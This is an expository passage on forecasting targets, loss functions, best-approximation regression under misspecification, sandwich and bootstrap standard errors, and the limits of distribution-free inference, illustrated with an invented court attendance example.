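The case for μ as the ideal forecast depends on squared error. *Assumption Lean Regression* also allows the true response surface to be a conditional median or another quantile, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which target goes with which loss. Suppose that defendants with a certain record are equally likely to face 1, 2, 2, 3 or 17 charges. The mean is 5 and the median is 2. Forecasting 5 gives an average squared error of 36.4, against 45.4 for forecasting 2. But if the loss is the absolute error, the size of the miss, forecasting 2 does better, with an average of 3.4 against 4.8 for forecasting 5.

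The target changes again if forecasts that are too low are penalized more than forecasts that are too high. Let the loss per unit of error be α when the forecast is too low and 1 − α when it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − α for each outcome below it and reduces the loss at a rate of α for each outcome above it. These changes balance when a share α of outcomes lies below the forecast, so the best forecast is the α-quantile. If forecasting too few charges is penalized three times as heavily as forecasting too many, α is 0.75 and the best forecast in the example is 3.

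When the response is yes or no, minimizing expected absolute error leads to a forecast of 0 or 1 rather than a probability. For defendants with a 0.40 probability of failing to appear, the median of Y is 0. A forecast of 0, which says that everyone in the group will appear, has an expected absolute error of 0.40, compared with 0.48 for a forecast of 0.40. If the two kinds of error have different weights, the best forecast is still 0 or 1, but the threshold between them changes. In the court paper, a false prediction that someone will fail to appear counts twice as much as a missed failure, so the best forecast is 1 only if the probability exceeds two thirds, which no group in the first table reaches. A court that knows μ can work out the best forecast for any such weights, because the probability of a 1 determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no response. Knowing the mean isn't enough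 for the number of charges, since a mean of 5 is compatible with many different medians.

Judging forecasters by a loss that does not match the target can rank a poor forecaster above a well-informed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true conditional expectation, while a pessimist said 0.05 every day. Under squared error the informed forecaster won, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61. Under absolute error the pessimist won, with 0.96 against 0.97. The informed forecaster would have averaged 0.86 by giving the conditional median instead. Gneiting recommends that anyone who asks for a forecast either state the loss in advance or name the target, such as the mean, and then use a loss that suits it.

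Gneiting cites a 1971 theorem by Leonard Savage that describes a family of losses for which the mean is the best forecast. For yes-or-no responses, the family includes both squared error and the loss that logistic regression minimises, so μ is the best forecast under either. The two losses can still lead to different fitted curves when the model cannot reproduce μ.

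## The approximation that a fitted model estimates

No straight line passes through failure rates of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45 for defendants with zero, one and two missed hearings, so a court that fits a line to them cannot be estimating the true surface. As the court adds more defendants to the file, the least squares line converges to the best linear approximation to the surface under P. The fitted line estimates this approximation whether or not the model is correct.

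### The best line in the population

Let X stand for the list (1, X₁, …, Xₚ), where the 1 allows for an intercept, and write β'X for β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ. The best line has the coefficients that minimize E(Y − β'X)². At the minimum, a tiny change in any coefficient leaves the loss the same, which gives the condition E[X(Y − β'X)] = 0. Solving for β gives

β(P) = E[XX']⁻¹E[XY].

The inverse exists as long as no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. With one predictor, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, and the line passes through the point where both variables equal their means.

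The same coefficients minimize the approximation gap, E(μ(X) − β'X)², because the noise does not depend on β. Least squares therefore estimates the linear function closest to μ, even though nobody observes μ.

In the court example, 40% of defendants have no missed hearings, 30% have one and 30% have two. The best line is 0.263 + 0.102x, which forecasts 0.263, 0.365 and 0.467. The gap is 0.0005, while the noise is 0.221, so using the wrong formula adds almost nothing to the court's average forecast error.

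Buja and colleagues call β(P) a statistical functional, meaning a rule that assigns numbers to a joint distribution. The rule returns μ's coefficients when μ is linear, and it is still well defined when μ is curved. Adding a predictor changes the rule. The slope for missed hearings was 0.15 without transport as a predictor and 0.10 with it. *Models as Approximations II* treats these as two different quantities, neither of them a biased version of the other.

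Each response then splits into a linear part, a nonlinearity and noise:

Y = β'X + η(X) + ε, where η(X) = μ(X) − β'X and ε = Y − μ(X).

In the court example, η is −0.013, 0.035 and −0.017 for the three groups. The average of these values, weighted by the groups' shares, is zero, and it is still zero if each value is first multiplied by its group's number of missed hearings. This always happens, because if η had a nonzero mean or were correlated with a predictor, changing a coefficient would bring the line closer to the surface. The noise ε meets a stronger condition, averaging zero at every x, so it is uncorrelated with every function of the predictors. Adding x² to the formula may therefore reduce η but can't reduce ε.

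Both properties follow from the definitions, so they are not assumptions that need checking. They are much weaker than what textbooks require of an error term. The predictors completely determine η, and ε may be larger at some predictor values than at others.

### How the target depends on the predictors

Suppose there is no noise and Y is exactly X². If X is uniform on (0, 1), the means of X, X² and X³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance of X and Y is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, which is also the variance of X, so the slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The variance of Y is 16/180, the line accounts for 15/180, and the gap is the remaining 1/180. Here is the same calculation for a wider range:

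| X uniform on | Best line | Approximation gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1/6 + x | 1/180, or 0.006 |
| (0, 2) | −2/3 + 2x | 16/180, or 0.089 |

The slope doubled and the gap grew sixteenfold, although Y depends on X in the same way in both rows. When the model is misspecified, the target of estimation depends on where the predictors fall. Buja and colleagues prove that some change in the distribution of the predictors will change β(P) if and only if μ is nonlinear. The argument from ancillarity therefore requires a correct model.

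Two research teams can therefore be estimating different slopes even when they use the same predictors, response and formula, and the populations they study have the same true surface. Buja and colleagues suggest this as one reason the studies in a meta-analysis may disagree. With one predictor, the teams could easily see that their cases covered different ranges, but with many, the difference might lie in how the predictors occur together, which the teams might not be able to detect.

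A model also looks better when the predictors cover a narrow range. If the noise in the example had a variance of 0.1, the narrow range's gap of 0.006 would be hard to notice, while the wider range's gap of 0.089 would nearly double the expected squared error. Buja and colleagues add that even the most successful theories in physics are acceptable approximations only within limits.

### Well-specification and reweighting

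Buja and colleagues call a regression functional well-specified for a given distribution of Y given X if its value does not depend on the distribution of the predictors. The slopes of the best line are well-specified exactly when μ is linear, regardless of the noise. The coefficients of a logistic regression are well-specified exactly when the logistic model is correct.

Some familiar quantities are almost never well-specified. For example, a court's overall rate of failures to appear changes with the mix of defendants unless μ is constant, even though the rate seems unrelated to the predictors. According to *Models as Approximations II*, exact well-specification is an ideal, and real data show only degrees of misspecification.

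The definition leads to a test. Multiply the joint density by a weight w(x) that depends only on the predictors and averages 1. The density of the predictors becomes w(x)p(x), but in the conditional density of the response the weight cancels:

w(x)p(y, x) / w(x)p(x) = p(y | x).

The analyst can thus imitate a population with differently distributed predictors and the same surface by reweighting the observed cases. A well-specified slope stays the same, apart from sampling error. But in the example with X uniform on (0, 2), the slope is 2 with equal weights, close to 1 if cases with X below 1 get nearly all the weight, and close to 3 if cases with X above 1 do.

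White proposed tests of this kind in 1980 and advised trying several weight functions. Buja and colleagues use a bell-shaped weight, centre it on each of the nine deciles of one variable in turn, and refit the regression each time. They plot the slope against the weight's position, add the results from 199 resampled data sets to show the uncertainty, and test whether the slope differs between the two ends.

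One application of the diagnostic uses data from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The response is the number of homeless people on the street in each tract. The predictors are median household income, the percentage of minority residents, and the percentages of vacant, residential, commercial and industrial lots. In the ordinary regression, one more percentage point of vacant lots is associated with 4.6 more homeless people. Under reweighting, this slope is larger in tracts with many minority residents and in tracts with low incomes. The slope for minority residents is small and insignificant in the ordinary regression, but under reweighting it is negative where minorities make up about 20% of residents and positive where they make up about 80%.

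Turning vacant lots into parks could still have a causal effect even though the slope varies. The variation suggests that no single number could describe the effect, but if the effect exists, the plots indicate which tracts to start with. Buja and colleagues call such diagnostics search expeditions. With six predictors and several plots for each, some of the patterns may be due to chance.

### Sampling variation without noise

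A fitted line differs from the best line because of noise and because of the particular predictor values in the sample. To separate the two, let β̂ be the fitted coefficients, and let b be the coefficients that least squares would give if the analyst knew μ at every predictor value in the sample and fitted the line to those values. Then

β̂ − β(P) = (β̂ − b) + (b − β(P)).

Noise causes the first difference. The second made the slope vary between 1 and 3 in the earlier noise-free samples from Y = x², and it vanishes if μ is linear. The second difference belongs in the standard error because it varies from sample to sample around a value close to zero and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the effect of noise does. Some statisticians would call it a bias, since misspecification is often called "model bias", but Buja and colleagues firmly reject this.

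An analyst who treats the predictors as fixed takes b as the target. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng argue that a target of this kind, which averages over the sample's own values of some variables, is sometimes more interesting, and the estimator's variance is generally smaller for it. It suits a study of the tracts or defendants already in the data. Forecasting involves new cases with different predictor values, so β(P) is the natural target.

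For large samples, the variance of β̂ around β(P) is approximately

(1/n) E[XX']⁻¹ E[δ²XX'] E[XX']⁻¹, with δ = η(X) + ε.

Statisticians call this the sandwich, with the two inverses as the bread and the middle term as the meat. To estimate it, we replace expectations with sample averages and δ with the residuals, the differences between the responses and the fitted line. A single squared residual is a poor estimate of the variance at its x, but the average over all cases is reliable in large samples. This is White's estimator, which is best known for handling noise of unequal size. Buja and colleagues stress his less familiar result that it also works when the surface is curved.

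With a single predictor, the difference from the usual formula is easy to see. Write r for a residual and d for the distance of x from its sample mean. The two estimates of the slope's variance are

- (Σr²/n) / Σd² under the usual formula, apart from a small correction to n, and
- Σr²d² / (Σd²)² under the sandwich.

The two standard errors agree if the size of the residuals is unrelated to the distance from the centre. When Y is X² and X is uniform on (0, 1), the best line is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle. The residuals are therefore largest at the ends, where a case has the most influence on the slope. With 100 cases the standard error of the slope is about 0.032, but the usual formula gives about 0.026 because it treats the curve as noise of equal size everywhere. If the residuals were largest near the centre, the usual standard error would be too big. In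 theory the ratio of the two standard errors can take any positive value. Buja and colleagues expect the usual one to be too small more often than too large, since curves tend to depart most from a line at the extremes.

The bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error without a formula. The analyst draws n whole cases from the data at random, with replacement, refits the line, and repeats this many times. The spread of the slopes estimates the standard error. Because each case includes both x and y, the predictors vary between the artificial samples as they would between real ones. Another version keeps the predictor values fixed and resamples only the residuals, which requires the response surface to be linear. David Freedman found in 1981 that resampling whole cases does not require linearity. Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich is the limit of the case bootstrap, after rescaling,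 as the size of the artificial samples goes to infinity.

They computed all three standard errors for the Los Angeles tracts, using 100,000 bootstrap samples. The t-value is the slope divided by its standard error, and a slope is conventionally considered significant if its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2.

| Predictor | Sandwich ÷ usual | Bootstrap ÷ usual | Usual t-value | Sandwich t-value |
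|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.58 | 0.61 | −0.98 | −1.70 |
| Residential lots | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Minority residents | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Commercial lots | 1.45 | 1.44 | 2.70 | 1.86 |
| Vacant lots | 1.51 | 1.53 | 5.14 | 3.40 |
| Industrial lots | 1.84 | 1.80 | 2.82 | 1.53 |

The sandwich and bootstrap standard errors agree closely, but the usual standard errors are too large for some coefficients and too small for others. An analyst who relied on the usual ones would report clear associations for commercial and industrial lots that the sandwich and bootstrap standard errors do not support.

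These ratios are estimates, and when Buja and colleagues tested each one against chance, only the ratio for industrial lots was significant. A few extreme tracts may partly explain that ratio, because the discrepancy for industrial lots disappeared under a regression method that limits the influence of outlying responses, while the discrepancy for vacant lots stayed at about 50%. The sandwich is also very sensitive to extreme values, and it is less precise than the usual formula when the model is correct. Its justification assumes independent draws from P, so it does not help with the dependence that Berk and Freedman warned about.

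### Likelihoods and scoring rules

Any loss L can replace squared error. The target is then the parameter value θ(P) that minimizes the expected loss E[L(θ; Y, X)]. If L is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed response, minimizing it is maximum likelihood. The analyst uses the model to obtain a loss function and does not have to believe the model is true. Larry Wasserman, in *Discussion* (2014), calls this weak modelling, which means assuming the model while constructing a method but not while interpreting the results or studying how the method behaves.

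Squared error and the logarithmic loss of logistic regression are both proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probability is the best forecast under either. The two therefore agree if the model is correct. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015; final version 2016) shows that they can disagree when it isn't.

In one of their simulations, X is uniform on (0, 10) and the true probability is 1/(1 + e^(−√x)). The forecaster fits the curve 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), which has the wrong shape. With a million cases, so that estimation error hardly matters, the logarithmic loss gives θ = 0.43 and squared error gives 0.57. The forecasts that follow from these values are:

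| x | True probability | Logarithmic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| 10 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

The curve fitted with squared error gives the better forecast at 2, and the curve fitted with logarithmic loss gives the better forecast at 10. More data would not help us choose between the curves, because each is the best approximation under its own loss.

The choice matters to people who act on the forecasts. Elliott and colleagues imagine a coastal town with a storm forecast. Fishermen stay in harbour even if the probability is fairly low, since they could lose their boats or their lives in a storm. Restaurant owners lose more from a false alarm, so they cut their staff only if the probability is high. If the table gave storm probabilities, an owner with a threshold of 0.75 would cut her staff at x = 2 under squared error but not under the logarithmic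 loss.

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no response amounts to a weighted average of the losses of people with different thresholds. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic loss weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so someone with a threshold of 0.05 counts more than five times as much as someone with a threshold of 0.50. A forecaster who picks a rule out of habit therefore favours some users over others without meaning to. In the simulations, the logarithmic loss and other common rules led to different decisions in up to 17.5% of cases at some thresholds.

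Elliott and colleagues found that the choice makes no difference under certain symmetry conditions, which they consider quite restrictive. In a simulation that met them, with X uniform on (−2.5, 2.5), all six rules gave a θ of about 0.22. When they drew X from (−1, 4) and kept the same surface, the values ranged from 0.45 to 0.68.

Ghanem and Kuffner (2019), in *Discussion*, brought this result to the attention of Buja's group. In response, Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations—Rejoinder*, showed that changing the scoring rule is a form of reweighting. If q is the model's probability, the best θ solves

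E[(Y − q) w(q) ∂q/∂θ] = 0,

where w(q) is 1 for squared error and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic loss. In a logistic model ∂q/∂θ is q(1 − q)X. The logarithmic loss cancels the factor q(1 − q), but squared error leaves it in, so a case with a forecast of 0.99 gets only a twenty-fifth of the weight of a case with a forecast of 0.50. This is why squared error tolerated the larger miss at x = 10. If the model is correct, Y − q averages zero at every x and no weighting can change the solution. Disagreement between scoring rules in a large sample is therefore another sign of misspecification.

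### When the data choose the class of functions

So far the class of functions has been fixed in advance. Many forecasting methods use the data to choose the class, and defining their targets takes more care.

A simple kernel method forecasts the response at x₀ by averaging the responses of nearby cases, giving closer cases more weight. Buja and colleagues write its target as

E[Y K(X − x₀)] / E[K(X − x₀)],

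where K is the weight. This is an average of μ over the neighbourhood. Take Y = X² with X uniform on (0, 1), and give equal weight to all cases within 0.1. At x₀ = 0.5 the target is 0.253, very near the true 0.25. At x₀ = 1 all the neighbours lie on one side, and the target is 0.903 instead of 1. As long as the width stays the same, more data will not correct this. In practice analysts choose a narrower width when they have more cases, so the target moves towards μ as the file grows.

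Analysts can also use kernels to create a new predictor from each case on file, which measures how similar a defendant is to that case. With 500 cases there are 500 predictors, and a different sample would supply different ones. The analyst usually penalizes large coefficients to prevent overfitting. For a given penalty, the fitted model still estimates a definite target, the function that minimizes the expected loss plus the penalty, but this is generally not the function with the smallest expected loss.

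A regression tree divides the predictor values into cells and forecasts the average response in each. If the cells are fixed in advance, the target is the expectation of Y within each cell, and the theory of the best line applies, with cell indicators as the predictors. But the algorithm chooses the cells from the data. In the X² example, it might split at 0.6 in one sample and at 0.7 in another. For a new case at x = 0.65, the target is 0.653 in the first tree and 0.163 in the second, while the true value is 0.423. A random forest averages many trees grown on resampled data. If half of them split at each point, the average is 0.408, much closer to the true value than either tree's target.

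One can define the target of a forest, or of any method with tuned settings, as its average forecast at x over all possible samples of size n. This target is well defined, but it depends on n and every detail of the algorithm as well as on P. Alternatively, the analyst can use one part of the data to choose the cells or the width, then treat the class as fixed when estimating with another part. A forecaster may not need either definition, because held-out cases can be used to estimate the fitted function's expected loss under P.

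### Freedman's objection

In a 2006 paper reprinted as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), David Freedman argued that the sandwich estimator hardly helps when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, he argued, the sandwich may correct the standard error, but the parameter is probably meaningless, except perhaps as a descriptive statistic. He saw no reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

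King and Roberts (2015) argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* that if the two kinds of standard error differ a lot, the model is visibly wrong and other parts of the analysis probably suffer too. On this view, the Los Angeles table is a reason to look for a better model. Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, also dispute both the target and the case for the sandwich under moderate misspecification.

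Buja and colleagues reply that a parameter defined by best approximation isn't wrong in itself but needs an interpretation, which they give in terms of pairs of cases. The line through two cases has slope (y − y')/(x − x'). The least-squares slope is the weighted average of these slopes over all pairs, with weights proportional to (x − x')². For example, three cases of Y = X² at x = 0, 1 and 2 form pairs with slopes of 1, 3 and 2 and weights of 1, 1 and 4. The weighted average is (1 + 3 + 8)/6 = 2, which is the slope of the fitted line. With several predictors, the analyst replaces x with the predictor of interest minus its best linear forecast from the other predictors.

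Whatever the shape of the response surface, the slope is the average difference in Y per unit difference in X between pairs of cases, with more weight for pairs that are far apart in X. The target moved in the earlier example because, when Y is X², the slope for a pair is x + x', which is larger on average in a population with larger values of x.

The reply does not always provide a useful number. If Y is X² and X is symmetric around zero, the positive and negative slopes cancel and their average is zero, although X completely determines Y. Buja and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the rejoinder they admit that the interpretation does not extend far beyond linear least squares. A coefficient from a misspecified logistic regression has no equally simple interpretation. Freedman's exception for descriptive statistics thus covers much of what they defend. They claim that a good description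 is worth having and should come with a valid standard error.

Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Comment*, propose replacing regression parameters with predictive quantities as the usual target of inference. Tibshirani (2018), in *LOCO*, had already asked what one could say about a variable's importance without assuming any model for P. One answer is the increase in expected loss when the forecaster doesn't have the variable. For transport in the court example, the increase under squared error is 0.008. This figure has the same meaning whether the surface is straight or curved, and it measures how much the court's forecasts would improve if it asked about transport. In their reply, Buja and colleagues observe that such importance is always relative, because it measures only what a variable adds to the others. If a file contained two almost identical measures of transport, each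 would seem to have almost no importance.

Forecasters lose little by accepting most of Freedman's objection, because they don't need the slope to describe a real feature of the curve. They can use the line −1/6 + x if its expected squared error, which is 1/180 for cases drawn uniformly from (0, 1), is small enough for their purpose.

The objection does apply when someone asks about a particular case. At x = 0 the best line forecasts −1/6, while the true response is 0. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of the fitted value there is about 0.002, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.170 to −0.163. The interval is valid for the best line's value at x = 0, but it would be wrong to read it as an interval for the true response, which lies far outside it. The rejoinder suggests reweighting to check such forecasts. If the forecast for one defendant changes a lot as the weights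 shift, either the surface is strongly curved or there are too few similar defendants on file.

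## Why the distance from the true surface often cannot be known

In the invented court population, the best line had an approximation gap of 0.0005. Anyone can check that figure because the example states the true surface, but a real court has only its files. According to the 2014 argument, the court therefore doesn't know how close its model is to the true surface. This conclusion holds only if theory doesn't determine the formula, tests of a fitted formula can miss serious errors, and the court can't tell from the size of the forecast errors how much of them is noise.

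### Theory and diagnostics

Freedman argues in *Limits of Econometrics* that nobody can infer the right model from data unless a strong theory has already narrowed the candidates, and that the social sciences rarely have such theories. Physics sometimes supplies the formula. For example, the distance a dropped stone falls grows with the square of the time, so an analyst needs data only to estimate the constant. A theory of court attendance might predict that defendants who have missed hearings before are more likely to miss the next one, but a straight line, a logistic curve and any other rising function would all match that prediction.

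Analysts without a theory usually use diagnostics to look for patterns in the residuals that a correct model would not leave. The power of a diagnostic is the probability that it detects an error when one is present. Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics cannot have much power against general alternatives*, showed that power is low unless the analyst can say fairly precisely what kind of error to look for.

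Suppose the true surface is x + 0.3 cos(20πx), a rising line with ten ripples between 0 and 1. The noise has variance 0.25, and the analyst has 10,000 cases with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. A common check for curvature adds x² to the line and tests whether its coefficient is zero. Here the coefficient is about 0.03 and its standard error about 0.07, so the check will usually find nothing. If the analyst suspected ripples of this length and added cos(20πx) instead, the coefficient would be 0.3 with a standard error of 0.007, and the test would almost certainly detect them.

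Econometricians have designed omnibus tests to detect every kind of departure from a formula. *On the lack of power of omnibus specification tests* (2009) shows that, among departures near the limit of what a sample can reveal, even these tests have substantial power against only a limited family. The analyst usually doesn't know which family it is.

With a single predictor, the analyst could find the ripples by plotting the average response in narrow bins of that predictor. The court study had forty-one predictors, and even yes-or-no predictors would allow about 2.2 trillion different records. Residuals also become less informative as predictors are added. Buja and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Enno Mammen that, in models with many predictors, the residuals tend to have the distribution the model assumes, whatever the true distribution of the errors. For least squares, this happens because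 each residual mixes one case's error with a weighted sum of all the others, and sums of many errors tend towards a bell shape.

If a sample has at least as many predictors as cases, a linear formula can generally reproduce the expected response of every case, so a test at those points cannot detect a departure from linearity. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015) therefore tests the narrower hypothesis that a linear formula with only a few of the predictors is enough.

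The overall size of the residuals is also an unreliable guide, because it combines noise with the model's error. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) gives an example from research that infers hidden properties of a physical system from noisy measurements. A standard rule there is to accept a model if the typical residual is less than 1.5 times the typical noise. In the example, the noise is 0.01 and the model error is 0.0057. These add as squares, so the typical residual settles at about 0.0115. This is well under the limit of 0.015, so the wrong model is accepted however many measurements there are. Even a model error slightly larger than the noise would pass. A stricter limit would catch the error, but only because the researchers know how large the noise is, which courts do not.

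### Two populations that produce the same data

Suppose that 40% of defendants miss their hearings, and that the court records one predictor, a number between 0 and 1 with nine decimal places, which has about a billion possible values. In the first population, every defendant has a 0.4 probability of missing their hearing, whatever the predictor's value.

In the second population, someone tossed a biased coin once for each of the billion values before any defendant arrived, and wrote down a 1 with probability 0.4 and a 0 otherwise. Defendants whose value has a 1 stay away, and those whose value has a 0 come. The predictor completely determines the response, so the true surface jumps between 0 and 1 hundreds of millions of times.

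A researcher now draws 1,000 cases. The chance that any two of them share a value is about 1 in 2,000. If none do, the responses in either population are 1,000 independent outcomes, each with a 40% chance of being a 1. No plot or test can show which population they came from. The researcher forecasts 0.4 for everyone, with these results:

| Population | Noise | Approximation gap | Expected squared error |
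|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for everyone | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Jagged surface | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The error on held-out cases would be about 0.24 in both populations. That total could also divide differently between noise and gap. If the probability were 0.2 for a random half of the values and 0.6 for the rest, the noise would be 0.20 and the gap 0.04. The jagged population's file already contains everything that determines the response, so omitted variables do not cause the gap.

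Real surfaces are probably never this jagged. But the 1,000 cases provide no evidence against it, so anyone who rejects it is relying on a prior belief that similar defendants behave similarly. That belief is reasonable for age, because a few days' difference is unlikely to matter. It is less secure for combinations of forty-one predictors, since an old drug charge might matter only for young defendants with no recent arrests, and a few hundred cases might include no such defendants.

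### How far the limit extends

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a general result of this kind, closely related to earlier work by Vovk and others. Suppose a method gives an interval for a new defendant's probability of failing to appear, and for every possible distribution the interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, on average over samples and new defendants. Then, if predictor values never repeat, the interval must also contain the response itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. This follows because any such population has jagged counterparts that would produce the same kind of sample, and in a jagged population the true probability is always 0 or 1, so it equals the response.

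An interval that usually has to reach 0 or 1, without anyone knowing which, cannot be short. If everyone has the same probability t, with t no greater than 1/2, and the interval may miss with a probability α smaller than t, its average length must be at least

1 − α/(2t).

For t = 0.4 and α = 0.05 this is 0.94, almost the length of the whole interval from 0 to 1. The formula does not depend on the number of cases, so having a hundred million defendants instead of a hundred would not permit a shorter interval. The surface in this example is perfectly flat, but that does not permit a shorter interval either.

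The situation is different if predictor values repeat. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when the predictors can take only finitely many values and the response is bounded, intervals valid for every distribution shrink to zero width as the number of cases grows. The analyst can study the average response at each value.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out what happens in between. Let n be the number of cases in the sample and M be roughly the number of predictor values needed to cover most of the population. Short intervals are impossible when M is much larger than n², but possible when M is much smaller than n², even if M exceeds n and most values never appear in the sample.

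The square arises because the evidence comes from pairs of cases with the same predictor values. A thousand cases form 499,500 pairs. If there are 100,000 possible records, all equally common, about five of those pairs will match. With a billion possible records, almost certainly none will.

For two cases with the same predictor values, Lee and Barber's estimate of the squared distance between a forecast and the true surface reduces to the product of the two forecast errors. The noise in the two responses is independent, so it averages out of the product and leaves the squared distance. When the forecast is 0.4, the error is 0.6 for a defendant who stays away and −0.4 for one who comes. In the jagged population, two defendants with the same value always do the same thing, so the product is 0.36 in 40% of pairs and 0.16 in the rest, which averages 0.24. In the other population, the two defendants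 behave differently in 48% of pairs, where the product is −0.24, and the average over all pairs is 0. Both averages equal the true squared distances.

A court with a large file could estimate the gap for records that recur. Most of the pairs would come from defendants with common records, so the court would learn little about unusual ones. Lee and Barber also found that their lower limit on the interval's length stays the same when the analyst knows the predictors' exact distribution. If the response has no upper or lower bound, any interval valid for every distribution has infinite expected length.

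*A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression* (Györfi, Kohler and colleagues, 2002) describes methods whose gap from the true surface shrinks to zero as cases accumulate, for every distribution with a finite-variance response. It also proves that for any method, and any sequence of targets that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the gap is repeatedly at least about as large as the target. In that distribution the response contains no noise and the surface takes only two values, much like the jagged court population. A forecaster can therefore choose a method that will eventually get close to the surface, but cannot say how many cases that will take without further assumptions.

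### What forecast errors reveal about the gap

Held-out cases do reveal the total error, and comparing the total errors of two forecasts places limits on the gap. Let R(f) be the expected squared error of a forecasting function f, and let g be another function of the same predictors. The noise is the same for both, so R(f) − R(g) = gap(f) − gap(g). Neither the gap of g nor the noise can be negative, which gives

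R(f) − R(g) ≤ gap(f) ≤ R(f).

Suppose the response has variance 1, a straight line has an expected squared error of 0.80, and a random forest has 0.74. The line's gap from the true surface is between 0.06 and 0.80, and the forest's is between 0 and 0.74. The two gaps differ by exactly 0.06, but the forest might match the surface perfectly or be almost as far from it as the line is.

In practice the court estimates both errors from held-out cases. If the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 from case to case, 1,000 cases give a standard error of 0.016, so an average difference of 0.06 is strong evidence against the line. Finding a method that predicts better can therefore show that a model misses the true surface. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model is close to the surface, because all the methods tried may have missed the same features.

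Evidence that a model is close to the true surface has to come from elsewhere. If the total error is 0.02, the gap cannot be larger than 0.02, but forecasts of human behaviour are rarely that accurate. Repeated predictor values can also provide this evidence, as the matching pairs did.

The remaining option is to assume that the surface is smooth, so that near neighbours can replace exact matches. Suppose age is the only predictor, and the probability of failing to appear changes by at most 0.02 per year. The probabilities for two defendants born six months apart then differ by at most 0.01. Half the average squared difference between the responses of such pairs overstates their noise by at most 0.00005, apart from sampling error. Subtracting that figure from the total error gives an estimate of the gap.

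This becomes much harder with more predictors, because few defendants are similar on all of them. Lee and Barber cite the standard result that, if the analyst knows a limit on how fast the surface can change, confidence intervals for it can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of continuous predictors. Halving their length takes 8 times as many cases with one predictor and nearly 9 trillion times as many with forty-one. The analyst must also know in advance how smooth the surface is, because no method can achieve the rate possible for smoother surfaces while remaining valid for rougher ones.

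### How predictable are people's lives?

The Fragile Families Challenge shows how much a large search for better rival models can establish. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The challenge used a long-running study of thousands of American children, born around 2000, and their families. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. These were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Researchers could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers held back the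 outcomes for some of the other families for the final test.

The 160 teams that submitted predictions used many different methods. The best forecasts of grades and material hardship reduced the squared error by about 20% compared with predicting the average for everyone. The reduction was about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four predictors chosen by an expert did nearly as well.

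For grades, the best error was about 0.80 times the variance, so the noise can be no larger than that, but the challenge results give no lower limit. In principle, the 12,942 variables could have determined the children's grades in a complicated way that 160 teams failed to find with only a couple of thousand training cases. The predictions were also very similar. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the observed values. We would expect this agreement if the teams had come close to the true surface, but also if they had all missed the same details.

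Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They separate noise from the error caused by learning the best function from limited data. Noise can come from events after age nine, from things the survey did not ask about, and from answers that measured a family's circumstances badly. The interviews make it plausible that noise is large, because they revealed important events and relationships that were missing from the data. But the interviews cannot show what share of the 0.80 is noise, because nobody can observe the same child growing up several times.

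For some tasks, researchers can obtain something close to repeated responses. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2023), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use labels that express uncertainty to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If nine out of ten people say that a blurred picture shows an animal, the best single answer is wrong one time in ten, and averaging these error rates over all the pictures gives the lowest possible rate. On standard image collections, they found that recent neural networks may already have reached this limit or come close. The estimate depends on the assumption that disagreement between people reflects the true probabilities. Courts have no similar data, because a defendant either comes to a given hearing or does not.

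### The case for testing the model

Davison and colleagues are more optimistic about diagnostics. They expect a careful analyst to explore the data first, test the fitted model, and improve it until any remaining errors are barely detectable or irrelevant to the purpose. They also doubt that Buja and colleagues' test, which compares the usual standard errors with sandwich standard errors, fairly measures what diagnostics can do.

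One simulation compared tests on a surface that bends slightly away from a straight line. The bend shrinks as the sample grows, so it stays hard to detect. John Tukey's 1949 test for curvature detected it in 44% of samples with 50 cases and 46% of samples with 100 or 200, while the test by Buja and colleagues reported a problem in only 6% to 8%. In another simulation, the surface was straight but the noise increased with x. Cook and Weisberg's 1983 test detected this in 61% to 67% of samples, compared with 6% to 7% for the test by Buja and colleagues.

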